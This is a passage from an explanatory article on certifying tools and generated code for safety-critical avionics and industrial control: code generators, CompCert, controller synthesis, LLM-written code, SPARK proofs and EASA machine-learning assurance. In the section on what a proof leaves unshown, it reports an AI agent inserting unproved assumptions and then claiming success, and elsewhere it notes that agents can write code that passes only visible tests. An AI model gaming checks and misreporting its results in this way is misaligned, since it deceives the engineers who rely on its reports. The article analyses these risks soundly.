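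Whether qualifying a code generator saves time depends largely on how many software versions it is used for. If checking the generated code takes 1,500 hours per version and qualifying the generator takes 15,000, the developer breaks even at the tenth version. A vendor can break even sooner, since it can reuse much of the evidence for every customer.

### IEC 61508 classifies tools by what they can do

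IEC 61508-3 has three classes of off-line support tool, meaning tools used during development and not while the equipment runs. T1 tools, such as a text editor, produce nothing that can contribute to the executable code. T2 tools, such as a coverage analyser, can fail to reveal a defect but cannot create one. T3 tools, such as an optimising compiler, produce output that can contribute directly or indirectly to the executable code.

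The developer needs evidence that each T3 tool conforms to its specification or documentation. EL-Sayed (2024), in *IEC 61508*, a presentation from the testing company UL Solutions, lists a history of successful use and validation by testing among the acceptable kinds of evidence. The developer must record the validation results, have effective measures to control failures caused by tool faults, and qualify each new version. The generator in the stall example is a T3 tool in both projects because the class depends on what the tool produces. Checking the generator's output strengthens the case but does not change the class.

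EL-Sayed criticises this scheme because the requirements for T2 and T3 do not increase with the SIL. One of his own slides has a sample table for a SIL 2 product in which the only evidence for the compiler is its high reputation in the industry and the developers' successful use of it on many projects. This is some evidence that gross errors are rare, but it gives no information about the particular version, processor and optimisation settings in use.

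The draft third edition follows the aviation rule more closely. It grades the confidence a tool needs from 1 to 4, using the tool's effect, the safety impact and the chance that users will detect its errors. These are EL-Sayed's figures for a tool that can introduce errors into a safety function:

| Safety impact | Errors detected on the tool's own input or output | Errors detected on data derived from them | No such detection |
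|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | none | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

At the highest impact, the generator would need confidence level 1 in the first team's project, where reviewers check the C code directly, and level 4 if nobody detected its errors. Evidence about the tool's internal architecture and module tests is highly recommended only at level 4. A history of successful use is highly recommended at level 2 but only recommended at the other levels, so such a history alone would count for less in the most demanding cases.

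The committee draft, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), puts the scheme in a normative annex, so it would bind anyone who claims conformity. The final text reached the stage of registration for formal approval on 1 June 2026, according to *IEC 61508-3 ED3*, a page from Albania's standards body, DPS. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Until then, the 2010 classes apply.

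### When a diagram becomes the requirement

In model-based development, engineers express requirements or design as a diagram with a defined meaning. DO-331, the supplement that adapts DO-178C to this practice, distinguishes two kinds of model. A specification model describes what the software must do and replaces high-level requirements. A design model defines the data, the algorithms and the order of computation, and replaces low-level requirements. The stall diagram is a design model because a code generator can turn it into C without further decisions.

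The same model cannot serve as both, and it must always have requirements above it. Suppose an engineer draws the stall diagram from memory and forgets the airspeed block. The generated code will also leave out airspeed, and tests derived from the diagram will pass because they don't check it. Only a comparison with a separate requirement can reveal the omission.

Engineers can run a model on a desktop computer before any code exists. They can give it inputs for a slow aircraft in level flight and check whether it limits the elevator. They can also measure model coverage, which shows whether tests based on the requirements have exercised every part of the diagram. An unexplained maintenance switch in the diagram would show up here, as it did in the hand-written code.

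EASA limits the credit for such simulation. An applicant must identify each review or analysis objective that simulation is meant to satisfy, and justify in detail how simulation fully satisfies it. Reviews and analyses must cover the rest. A desktop simulation also does not run the object code on the aircraft's processor, where a different word length or compiler could change the result.

Unlike a trained network, code generated from a block diagram remains traceable. The generator can label each line of C with the block it came from, and each block has an author who can explain it.

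### A qualified generator or a checked one

Two commercial products illustrate the choice between qualifying a code generator and checking its output. Ansys supplies evidence for qualifying KCG, the code generator in its SCADE Suite modelling tool, at TQL-1. This is practicable because the SCADE language is small and has a precise mathematical definition, so the makers can state what counts as a correct translation of any diagram. Embedded Coder, from MathWorks, generates C from the much larger Simulink language. Aviation projects normally use it unqualified and check its output, partly with other tools.

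Pothon explains that a developer who uses a qualified generator may claim credit for all six of DO-178C's objectives for reviewing source code. These require the code to comply with the low-level requirements and the architecture, trace to the requirements, follow the coding standard, be verifiable, and be accurate and consistent. Engineers must still confirm that the generator processed the complete set of diagrams. They must also work out the code's longest running time and maximum memory use, which they can only do once the code exists.

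The credit can extend to low-level testing. In one scenario in DO-330's appendix, the developer qualifies the generator and then verifies only a representative set of input files, instead of testing each diagram's code separately. For this work, Ansys supplies sample programs containing the C constructs that KCG can emit. A team can compile them with its own compiler and test the result on its own processor.

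With Embedded Coder, teams save work by automating the checks. Simulink Code Inspector, another MathWorks tool, reads the model and the generated C separately, compares their structure, and records which code matches which block. If a team uses the inspector only to replace the review of that code, the tool falls under criterion 3 and must be qualified to TQL-5. The team must still review by hand whatever the inspector does not handle and run low-level tests on the object code, though it can derive many of those tests from the model.

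| Work at DAL A | Qualified generator (KCG) | Unqualified generator with a qualified checker (Embedded Coder) |
|---|---|---|
| Compare model with the requirements above it | Still necessary | Still necessary |
| Compare source code with model | Credit from qualification | Checker repeats it for every version |
| Analyse timing and memory use | Still necessary | Still necessary |
| Run low-level tests | Qualification plus representative samples may be enough | Necessary, often with automated help |
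| Check code added by the compiler | Still necessary | Still necessary |

The checked route is attractive because checking that the code matches the model is far easier than writing the translator, and the team can change generator versions without requalifying the generator. But the checker must be able to find the generator's mistakes. Another discussion in DO-330's appendix, which Pothon summarises, warns about a single error that affects both tools, for example through a shared library, and suggests using separate teams or different technical approaches. This is a reasonable concern when both tools come from the same company. If both misinterpreted a Simulink block in the same way, the comparison would succeed even though the C code was wrong.

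Neither route verifies the model itself. Pothon points out that qualifying a code generator gives confidence only that what is in the model is in the code.

### Why the object code needs its own check

When a generator produces C, a compiler must still translate it into object code. Aviation developers rarely qualify compilers, because they run their tests on the object code. If the compiler turned "and" into "or", the stall tests would fail, just as they would if a programmer had made the same mistake.

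This leaves a small gap, because engineers usually measure coverage on the source code, and a compiler can add branches that do not appear there. Morton's *Object Code Verification and DO-178C Objective A7-9* gives the example of array boundary checks. Suppose the stall program looks up its minimum airspeed in a table with ten entries, one for each flap setting. The source line contains no decision, so one test covers it. But the compiler inserts a check that the position lies within the table, and a jump to an error routine if it does not. Even full MC/DC on the source doesn't show what the elevator computer does after that jump.

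This is why level A requires separate checks on untraceable object code. Developers can find such code by studying the compiler instead of every program it compiles. AdaCore's *Source Code to Object Code Traceability Study* analyses the code one version of its Ada compiler generates to identify the untraceable parts. It follows CAST-12, a 2002 paper by a group of certification authorities. LDRA notes that the paper is now defunct, but DO-178C still contains the requirement it clarified.

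Optimisation makes this harder because an optimising compiler may merge, reorder or delete the code for several source lines. *Formally Verified Optimizing Compilation in ACG-based Flight Control Software* (Bedin França et al., 2012) describes the usual solution in a level A flight-control program. The developers turned optimisation off so that each source pattern always produced the same recognisable pattern of instructions, although this made the code slower.

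### CompCert replaces trust in the translation with a proof

Bedin França and colleagues evaluated an alternative called CompCert, an optimising C compiler developed by Xavier Leroy and colleagues in France. In *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler* (2009), Leroy described the proof that if CompCert successfully compiles a C program whose behaviour the language defines, the resulting assembly code behaves in a way that the C program allows. The proof assistant Coq checks every step.

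CompCert's proof begins with mathematical definitions of what a C program and an assembly program do at each step. CompCert translates the program in a series of passes, and each pass has its own proof. Suppose one pass replaces the assignment "x = 2 + 3" with "x = 5". The proof for that pass first defines when a state of the original program matches a state of the new one, which here means that every variable has the same value in both. It then shows that whenever two states match and the original program takes a step, the new program can reach a state that matches the original's next state. In this example, x equals 5 in both programs after the assignment, so their states still match.

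If the programs start in matching states, they stay matched however long they run. A further condition prevents the new program from stalling for ever while the original continues. Together, the proofs for all the passes link the C source to the assembly code. Because the assembly program can behave in only one way for given inputs, its behaviour must be one the source permits.

Some CompCert passes check a result instead of proving the program that produced it, much like the checked route for generators. For example, assigning variables to the processor's registers is difficult, so CompCert can use an unproved program to find an assignment. That program may be slow or find a poor assignment, but a proved checker stops the compilation if the assignment is wrong.

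The theorem doesn't cover C programs that read past the end of an array, because the language gives that operation no defined meaning. The programmer must exclude such errors by other means. The theorem also doesn't cover how long the code takes to run, or the assembler and linker that produce the final file. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines other places where an error could enter, including the mathematical models of the C language and of the processor.

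For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen, Eide and colleagues built Csmith, which generates random C programs for testing compilers. Each program has only one correct result and prints a checksum of its variables at the end. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and optimisation settings, then compared the checksums. Any disagreement meant that at least one compiler was wrong.

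"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. At first this included CompCert, but its silent errors came from a front end that its developers had not yet proved correct. CompCert's model of one processor also put no limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, but the assembler rejected the result, so this did not produce a wrong program.

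Csmith, which tests compilers with random programs, found none of the errors in CompCert's proved optimisation passes that it had found in the other compilers. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, CompCert's development version was the only compiler tested for which Csmith could not find wrong code. This is strong evidence that the proof removes a real class of error. The bug counts don't show how often an ordinary compiler would generate wrong code for flight software, though, because random programs combine features in ways that engineers rarely do, and many of the bugs needed optimisations that flight software projects turn off.

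A proof does not exempt a compiler from qualification. When developers use formal methods to build a tool for TQL-1 to TQL-4, EASA expects the tool's qualification plan to identify the objectives those methods affect and describe how the planned work will satisfy them. Outside aviation, *CompCert: Practical Experience on Integrating and Qualifying a Formally Verified Optimizing Compiler* (Kästner et al., 2018) describes using the compiler's proof as part of the case for an engine controller on emergency generators in nuclear power plants.

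### Controllers computed from a specification

Controller synthesis goes further than code generation. An engineer states what must always hold, and an algorithm works out what the controller should do. Suppose a tank overflows at level 4, and the engineer requires that it never overflow. In each cycle, 0 or 1 unit flows in, and an open drain removes 1 unit. A command to open the drain takes effect in the next cycle.

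The algorithm treats this as a game against the inflow. It first marks level 4 as lost, then looks for states from which the inflow can cause an overflow whatever the controller does. It marks level 3 with the drain closed as lost too, because one more unit causes an overflow before the drain can open. At level 2 with the drain closed, the controller can prevent an overflow by commanding the drain to open. The level may rise to 3, but the drain will then be open and can match the inflow. No other state is lost, so the algorithm stops.

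The remaining states determine the controller. It must command the drain to open at level 2 if the drain is closed, and keep it open at level 3. No requirement mentions level 2. That number comes from combining the overflow limit with the delay. Deriving it this way weakens line-by-line traceability, much as training a neural network does, but an engineer can still reconstruct the reason for each command, which is not possible for a weight in a network.

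Engineers call such a controller correct by construction, meaning that it satisfies the specification for every sequence of inputs the stated assumptions allow, including sequences no tester would think of. The method can also show that a requirement is impossible to meet. If up to 2 units could flow in per cycle, the tank could gain a unit every cycle even with the drain open, and the synthesiser would report that no controller exists. An engineer working by hand might discover this much later.

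The guarantee does not cover mistakes in the specification. If the engineer assumes an inflow of at most 1 unit and a pump delivers 2, the tank can overflow from level 2 even though the controller does what the algorithm computed. The specification can also be too weak. If it only forbids overflow, a controller can satisfy it by leaving the drain open permanently, but the tank then holds nothing the plant can use. Engineers therefore have to review the assumptions against the physical equipment and test the finished system, as they would for any other requirement.

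Synthesis also becomes harder as systems grow. Twenty on-off signals give about a million states, and synthesis from general temporal logic, the usual language for requirements about sequences of events, can take time doubly exponential in the length of the specification. *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Piterman, Pnueli and Sa'ar, 2006) made the problem more manageable by restricting the form of the requirements. This helps with interlocks and mode switching, but good aircraft handling remains hard to specify.

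The synthesiser may contain bugs. If its output goes into an aircraft unchecked, the synthesiser meets criterion 1 of DO-178C, and under IEC 61508 it is a T3 tool. Using a separate program to check the output often takes less work than qualifying the synthesiser. For the tank, the checker only needs to confirm that none of the 14 transitions (seven safe states with two possible inflows each) leads to a lost state. It can catch an error in the synthesiser, but if both programs use the same wrong inflow limit, the checker will accept a controller that lets the tank overflow.

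## Control code written by large language models

A large language model can turn an English requirement for stall protection into C. An engineer can read that C, trace it to the requirement and test it, so it is much closer to a programmer's work than to a table of trained weights. The model's status as a tool is a harder problem. If its code is used in level A software without full verification, DO-178C requires the model to be qualified at TQL-1, the strictest level. Under IEC 61508, the model is a T3 tool, like any other code generator.

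### Why a language model is hard to qualify

Tool qualification begins with a statement of what the tool must do. The makers of a block-diagram generator can specify its output for any diagram, but a language model accepts any text. Given the prompt "limit the elevator when the aircraft is slow", it might reasonably return any of thousands of C programs, or a question about the speed threshold. Nobody can specify the right output for every prompt, so engineers have no complete set of requirements from which to derive the TQL-1 tests.

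The same prompt can also produce different programs, because language models usually sample their output. A team that runs the model itself can switch off sampling, but a small change to the prompt's wording may still produce a different program. A good result from one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the next will be good. Embedded Computing Design's *Embracing Static Analysis in the AI Era* (2026) argues that DO-178C and similar standards require auditable, reproducible evidence, which an AI agent's probabilistic output cannot provide. That is a good reason not to rely on a model's output as proof that its code is correct, but it does not rule out using the code. Human programmers also write different programs from the same requirement, and the standards address this by requiring verification of the program.

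Frequent model updates also make qualification harder in practice. IEC 61508 requires developers to qualify each new version of a tool, but suppliers now release new models every few months and may withdraw the old ones. A team could avoid repeated qualification by keeping a fixed copy of an open-weight model, but it would still lack a specification to qualify the model against.

In *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, Seres (2025) concludes that qualifying language models under DO-330 is not currently feasible. He proposes instead to record which requirements, code, tests and documents came from a model, and whether anyone has reviewed them. Seres works for Astra Labs, which sells software that applies language models to assurance work.

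### Verifying everything the model produces

The remaining option for code from a large language model is to verify it as if a new programmer had written it, as with any unqualified generator. EASA wrote in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026 that tools whose outputs are "fully and independently verified may not require qualification". If an organisation relies on an output in a safety-related activity without such verification, EASA expects it to qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

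This applies the existing aviation rule to AI. The paper discusses AI tools in general and does not mention code generators, so it does not amount to approval of using language models to write code. It is a discussion paper, not a means of compliance, and it does not define "independently".

"Fully" covers the low-level requirements as well as the code. If a developer gives the model only the high-level stall requirement, the generated code will settle details that the requirement leaves open, such as what happens when the angle reading is invalid. Suppose the code keeps using the last valid angle indefinitely. If the developer then uses the model to write low-level requirements from the code, one of them will specify that behaviour. The code will comply and the test will pass, although nobody has considered whether it is safe to fly for an hour on an old reading. A person has to notice this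 choice and pass it to the safety assessment as a derived requirement.

An experiment by AdaCore, which sells the SPARK language and its tools for proving programs correct, shows how an old program can become the specification for its replacement. An agent translated a C++ service into about a thousand lines of SPARK. It then ran both versions on the same inputs and corrected the differences, usually by changing the new code to match a quirk of the old. This is right if users depend on the old behaviour, but otherwise it turns an accident in the old program into a requirement for the new one.

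Reviewers may also have too much to read. Camacho and Krilenko (2026), in *Tool integration provides AI with the guardrails needed for embedded code generation*, argue that the main problem with AI coding assistants is scale, because a model can write hundreds or thousands of lines a day and ordinary code review cannot keep up. Both work for Parasoft, which sells testing tools, and they do not measure the review load, but a rough calculation supports their claim. If a reviewer can carefully compare 150 lines an hour with the requirements for four hours a day, a model that writes 3,000 lines a day needs five reviewers. A team can have the model write less code, but then it saves only the time its programmers would have spent typing.

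Camacho and Krilenko recommend automating more of the checks. Static analysis tools can check generated code for breaches of MISRA C, a set of rules against error-prone uses of the C language, and return the findings to the model for repair. The article gives no figures for how often generated code complies. Even full compliance would not rule out the most important errors, since a stall program that omits airspeed can follow every MISRA rule.

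Their suggestion for structural coverage is riskier. They propose that AI find code that the tests have not exercised and write new tests to reach it, up to MC/DC. Coverage analysis can reveal the leftover maintenance flag in the stall code only because no test based on the requirements sets it. If a model reads the code and adds a test that sets the flag, coverage rises to 100% and the flag stays in the aircraft. Coverage from generated tests is therefore useful evidence only if each test traces to a requirement. A better measure of the tests themselves would be to plant mistakes in the code, such as an exclusive "or" in place of "or", and count how many the tests detect.

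### When one model writes the code and the tests

Verification works best when different checks miss different errors. If review and testing each miss one error in ten, one in a hundred escapes both when their misses are independent, but one in ten does when they miss the same errors.

Suppose the stall requirement gives a minimum airspeed of 110 knots, but the sensor reports metres per second. If a model writes code that compares the raw reading with 110, the program treats every speed below 110 metres per second, or about 214 knots, as too slow. If the same model writes the tests, it may repeat the unit error. A test that supplies a reading of 100 and expects the elevator to be limited then passes, as do the four tests for MC/DC. The error becomes visible only when someone connects the program to a real airspeed sensor or to a simulator that somebody else built.

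Seres gives a cruder example from unit testing. A function converts a sensor reading into a temperature, and the generated test gets its expected value by calling the same function. The test compares the function's output with itself, so it can never fail.

A second session of the same model is likely to misread an ambiguous requirement in the same way as the first because it has the same weights, even though it has no record of the first session and is formally a separate reviewer. Using another supplier's model should help somewhat, although the two have probably learned from much of the same public code. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, suggests having independent agents derive programs and tests from the same standard. This would take little enough work that one could measure how often their mistakes coincide. Until someone measures this for control code, a project has little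 basis for treating two models as independent in DO-178C's sense. It is safer for people to write or closely review the tests for each requirement.

AI review can still find errors that people miss, especially if someone tells the model what the program should do. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment on 21 known logic bugs in four open-source projects, including the database SQLite. A logic bug breaks a rule that the program should follow. The researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the code from before each repair and counted a bug as found if the model submitted an input that made the old and repaired versions behave differently.

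| Method | Bugs found from code alone | Bugs found with the rule supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Fuzzing (running many generated inputs) with AI help | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |

Each method had three attempts per bug, so the figures overstate how many bugs a single review would find. They also come from general-purpose software. Even with three attempts, code review missed nearly half the bugs when the model had to infer the rule, which suggests that good requirements matter as much for an AI reviewer as for a human one.

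Newer models did better without the rule. Claude Opus 4.5 found five of the bugs and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Part of this improvement may come from memory, because recent models could recall most of the bugs that had become public by the end of 2024. Memory does not explain all of it, since Opus 4.5 found one of the nine bugs that no model recognised and Mythos 5.2 found five. These results do not show that a model can independently review a program it wrote, because people wrote the code in the experiment.

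### Experiments on factory controllers

Much of the published work on generated control code concerns programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the industrial computers that operate valves, motors and conveyors. A PLC works in repeated scans, usually many per second, in which it reads its inputs, runs its program and updates its outputs. The standard IEC 61131-3 defines PLC programming languages, including Structured Text, which looks much like ordinary code.

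LLM4PLC, an early system, passed each generated program through a grammar checker, a compiler and a model checker (a tool that searches a program's possible states for violations of a stated property), and returned any errors to the language model. According to *Domain Specific Benchmarks for Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), the share of programs that passed rose from 47% to 72% in an experiment on a real manufacturing testbed. The system also used better prompts and additional training, so the gain doesn't come from the checkers alone.

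Later systems differ in the feedback they use. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026) lists Agents4PLC, which uses formal verification; AutoPLC, which repairs code using error messages from a PLC vendor's compiler; and SemaPLC, which combines checks of the specification, compilation and run-time behaviour. To compare such methods, the study uses 301 Structured Text tasks with reviewed specifications. It runs each program and, after every scan, checks the outputs against a hidden reference. The model never sees the tests.

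Checking every scan matters because a program can reach the right final state too late. Suppose a conveyor must stop in the same scan in which its guard opens. If the program sets the motor output before it reads the guard signal, the conveyor stops one scan late. The program still compiles and passes a test that checks only the end of the run. Hiding the tests also matters, because an agent that can see them may write a program that passes them but fails in other cases.

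*PLCWorld* (2026) tests generated programs in a closed loop with a simulated plant, so a program's valve commands change the pressure it reads next. This can reveal faults that a fixed list of inputs cannot, such as a controller opening and closing a valve so abruptly that the pressure swings grow. *Spec2Control* (2025) is closer to plant engineering because it generates control logic from natural-language requirements and evaluates it on several plants.

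These benchmarks measure how often a model writes a good program, but an assessor of a safety function needs to know how many errors remain after verification. A model that passed 99% of 301 tasks would still have written three faulty programs, and an engineer could not tell from the score whether the next program was faulty too.

### Letting a prover accept or reject the code

Formal proof is a way to check generated code without relying on a human reviewer to stay attentive or on tests written by the same model. The model writes the program along with annotations that state what each part must do, and a conventional program called a prover tries to show that the code satisfies them for every possible input.

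Annotations in SPARK, a restricted form of the programming language Ada, include preconditions, which must hold before a procedure runs, and postconditions, which must hold afterwards. IEEE SecDev's *SPARK Tutorial Slides* (2019) describe a procedure that replaces one character in a string, with a precondition that the position lie within the string. For a five-character string, the prover accepts a call with position 2 and reports a problem at a call with position 10, before the program runs.

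The stall requirement could become this postcondition:

```
function Limit_Elevator
  (Airborne : Boolean; Angle, Speed : Float) return Boolean
with Post => Limit_Elevator'Result =
  (Airborne and (Angle > 14.0 or Speed < Min_Speed));
```

The prover, GNATprove, turns the program and its annotations into logical statements called proof obligations and passes them to automatic solvers. If the model leaves out airspeed, the solvers cannot prove the postcondition, and GNATprove may return a counterexample, such as an airborne aircraft at 5 degrees whose speed is too low. GNATprove would also reject the exclusive "or" that passes all four MC/DC tests. The model then revises the code or the annotations, and GNATprove checks them again.

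Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that a model's hallucinations do no harm in a proof, because the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. He is referring to checkers built from a small amount of verified code. GNATprove depends on several large solvers, so its users must trust more software.

This arrangement also fits the tool qualification rules, because a prover only checks code and needs at most TQL-4, even for level A software. AdaCore sells qualification kits for SPARK. The language model remains unqualified, and engineers must use other means to verify whatever the proof does not cover.

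The method has improved quickly. In early 2025, *Verifying LLM-Generated Code in the Context of Software Verification with Ada/SPARK* (Cramer and McIntyre, 2025) described a system that used a model to add annotations to existing programs. Philipp reports that the system fully proved 50.7% of the benchmark. In Philipp's experiment a year later, agents wrote the code, annotations and tests from written standards. He used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and then Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to build security software, including encryption routines and network protocols. GNATprove discharged all 49,280 proof obligations for about 78,000 lines of code. About a tenth of the obligations belonged to a component that a person had written.

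Most of these proofs ruled out only certain errors while the program was running, such as dividing by zero or reading outside an array. Philipp proved full functional correctness for a few components whose mathematics is simple enough to state, such as the AES cipher. Supervising the agents took little time. One encryption scheme took roughly six hours of supervision, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable version. That is about 40 times faster, or 20 times once Philipp counts his review and preparation, but these figures rest on a single comparison.

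AdaCore sells the same combination of AI code generation and SPARK proof for safety-critical work, in a product called GNAT Foundry. AdaCore's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software*, published on 26 November 2026, advertises that the product "proves every line". The prover can show only that the code satisfies its annotations, which may specify a great deal or almost nothing about what the code should do.

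Two larger projects have extended AI-written proofs to compiled programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the company's work with its partner Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude converted existing fuzz tests into specifications and then proved, for 239 entry points, that the program exits normally without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the proofs cover inputs under 64 MB in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux. Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, checked the proofs, according to *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* from the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Украина. One of the bugs the work exposed, in an image decoder, required an input of about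 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory, which ordinary testing would be unlikely to try.

Because these proofs concern the machine instructions, a compiler error cannot invalidate them. This is useful in aviation, where level A requires separate checks on code the compiler adds. But freedom from program crashes is a weak guarantee for a controller. A stall function that always returned "do not limit the elevator" would satisfy it. The proofs also cover only single-threaded programs that finish, while an elevator control program must keep running and meet a deadline every cycle.

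Google DeepMind has gone further by verifying the encryption library of the messaging application Signal. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that AI agents wrote about 1.2 million lines of proof about the protocol and 5.3 million more to show that the compiled program matches its specification. This suggests that the effort of proof may no longer limit full functional verification to very small programs. However, encryption is easier to specify than flight control because published standards already define most of the correct outputs exactly.

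### What a proof leaves unshown

The main danger is a correct proof of the wrong specification. Philipp's agent wrote a network program that had to combine several values in a fixed order to derive its encryption keys, but the agent swapped two of them. Every proof obligation succeeded because no annotation stated the order. The error appeared only when the program exchanged its first encrypted message with OpenSSH, an independent implementation of the same protocol. In another component, the agent encoded two bits per number, which is right for the smallest version of the scheme but wrong for the larger ones. The proofs also missed this error, but the published test values for the larger versions caught it.

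A stall program would raise the same problem. If the postcondition sets the limit at 14 degrees and the wing stalls at 12, the prover will accept a program that acts too late. If the model writes both the program and the postcondition, it can use the same wrong unit of airspeed in both. Only the prover is then independent of the model, so somebody has to check the specification against the aircraft. The specification is usually much shorter than the program, which reduces the reviewers' work but doesn't eliminate it. At DeepMind, the agents flagged 1% of the codebase for people to check, which is still about 65,000 lines if "codebase" means the roughly 6.5 million lines of proof.

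Models are also becoming good at writing specifications. According to ScienceToStartup's summary of a study on the verification benchmark CLEVER, Claude Code wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems, and the benchmark's own scoring also accepted them for 81.3%. The gap shows that human judgement and scoring rules can produce different results on whether a specification is right, even for small, well-defined problems. Inc. Russia reports that June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that specifications written by AI can give developers a false sense of security.

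An agent may also obtain a successful proof by weakening what it has to prove. When Philipp's agent could not prove some obligations, it inserted an instruction that makes GNATprove assume a statement without proof, and then reported success. Philipp noticed this on review and told the agent not to do it. The agent then excluded many parts of the code from proof. Philipp could not ban all exclusions, because some code, such as network communication, has to be outside SPARK. A safety project would therefore need a person to examine every assumption and exclusion, which a simple search can list.

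Errors in the compiler or runtime can also make a proven program fail. Philipp's results apply to the source code, and he used an ordinary compiler that could translate it wrongly. kirancodes's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified compression program and finding a buffer overflow that the proof did not cover. The overflow was in the runtime, the supporting software that every program in the proof language Lean needs. Engineers can reduce this risk by running the finished object code on the real processor. Embedded Computing Design's *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* explains that SPARK assertions used in a proof can also run as checks during this kind of testing.

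Some requirements for a controller also concern the program and the equipment together. The postcondition above describes a single call of the stall function, so it does not cover whether the elevator will switch rapidly between limited and free as the angle hovers around 14 degrees, which could make the aircraft hard to fly. An engineer who anticipates this can specify a delay or a second threshold and have the prover check it. Otherwise, engineers will have to find the problem in simulation or flight test, whether a person or a model wrote the code.

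## Evidence about training data, generalisation and failure rates

Nobody can trace a neural network's weights to requirements, so EASA proposes that developers supply evidence about how they produced the weights, an approach it calls learning assurance. The definition that Bezzecchi and colleagues quote covers planned actions to show, with adequate confidence, that the developers have found and corrected errors in a data-driven learning process. It also requires the resulting machine-learning constituent to meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise well enough and tolerate disturbances to its inputs.

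Traceability takes a different form for machine-learned models. Engineers link each dataset to its sources, and each version of the model to the data and settings that produced it. They can use these links to find out where a weight came from, but not whether its value is right. The evidence for correct behaviour is therefore mostly statistical, and it depends on how well the data represent real operation.

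EASA lists its objectives in the concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024). This guidance is preliminary and excludes models that keep learning in service. EASA (2026) opened a proposed new issue for comment until 12 August 2026, which adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and symbolic AI.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) analyses a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a no-entry sign. A camera on the aircraft takes a series of images, and a neural network reports whether each one contains a sign. The pilots are already looking out for signs, so a missing warning counts only as a minor failure condition.

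### The W-shaped process

Engineers traditionally draw development as a V, with requirements and design running down the left side and integration and testing up the right. A joint project of EASA and the company Daedalean added a second V in the middle for work on data and training, making the diagram a W.

| Step | Main EASA objectives | What the applicant delivers |
|---|---|---|
| Define the operational design domain | DA-02, DA-03, DA-07 | Requirements for the constituent, and a reviewed list of operating parameters with their ranges |
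| Set data requirements | DA-04, DA-05 | Rules for the origin, accuracy, labelling, coverage and independence of the data |
| Collect, label and split the data | DM-01 to DM-07 | Traceable training, validation and test sets, with the results of checks on them |
| Train | LM-01 to LM-07 | Architecture, loss function, settings, generalisation bounds and training records |
| Verify the trained model | LM-08 to LM-16 | Results on the test set and on noisy, extreme and out-of-domain inputs |
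| Implement the model | IMP-01 to IMP-05 | Inference code, and an analysis of every change to the model |
| Verify again on the target computer | IMP-06 to IMP-12, DM-08 | Repeated measurements, integration tests and a final check of the data |

For the sign detector, the operational design domain might include distances up to 85 metres, taxi speeds up to 30 knots, and ranges for daylight, rain and camera blur from vibration. EASA distinguishes this domain from the operational domain of the whole system, and the two can differ. If the network performs poorly in heavy snow, the developer may leave snow out of the network's domain. Aircraft will still taxi in snow, so the system must then detect that the network is outside its domain.

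A missing parameter is hard to discover because every later check compares the data with the same list of parameters. If nobody lists dirt on the signs, a developer can collect images for every listed condition and still have only clean signs. EASA relies on expert review to prevent this. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out that EASA sets objectives for defining the domain without prescribing methods. They propose a procedure that derives the parameters step by step from the system's users, tasks and operating conditions. For a collision-avoidance system, it produced a more detailed domain than others had defined for the same use, though the extra detail does not guarantee that the domain is complete.

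Developers then split the data into three sets. They fit the weights to the training set, compare versions of the model on the validation set, and keep the test set for the final measurement. According to EASA, the test set for a safety-related application should share no data points with the other two. Taken literally, this rule is too weak for video, because two frames taken a tenth of a second apart are different data points but almost the same picture. A network that has memorised one will probably recognise the other. Developers can avoid this problem by putting all the images from a given airport into the same set.

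Cleaning the data can also do harm. EASA warns that people or tools may introduce errors when they remove outliers. For example, an image of a half-buried sign may look like an outlier, but it shows a situation in which a distracted pilot would need the warning.

The applicant must show that training is reproducible. If ten runs with different random starting weights give miss rates between 4% and 15%, a good result from one run may not recur when the developer retrains the network. The applicant must also qualify the training environment to the extent that the safety case relies on it.

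Verification of the trained model starts with the test set, and reusing that set can make the model look better than it is. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of the network, each of which would miss 10% of signs in operation, and tests them all on the same 1,000 images. The best version will typically appear to miss only about 8%, purely by chance. EASA therefore notes that returning to an earlier step after a disappointing test may invalidate the test set, in which case the developer needs a new one.

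After installing the model on the aircraft's computer and repeating the measurements there, the applicant checks whether the verification was complete. EASA asks for coverage of the operational design domain, including all pairs of its parameters, because code coverage would reveal little. Ten parameters with five ranges each give 1,125 pairs of ranges, compared with nearly ten million combinations of all ten. Testing every pair is feasible, but it may miss a failure that occurs only when rain, low sun and a dirty lens coincide.

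### Testing whether the data are complete and representative

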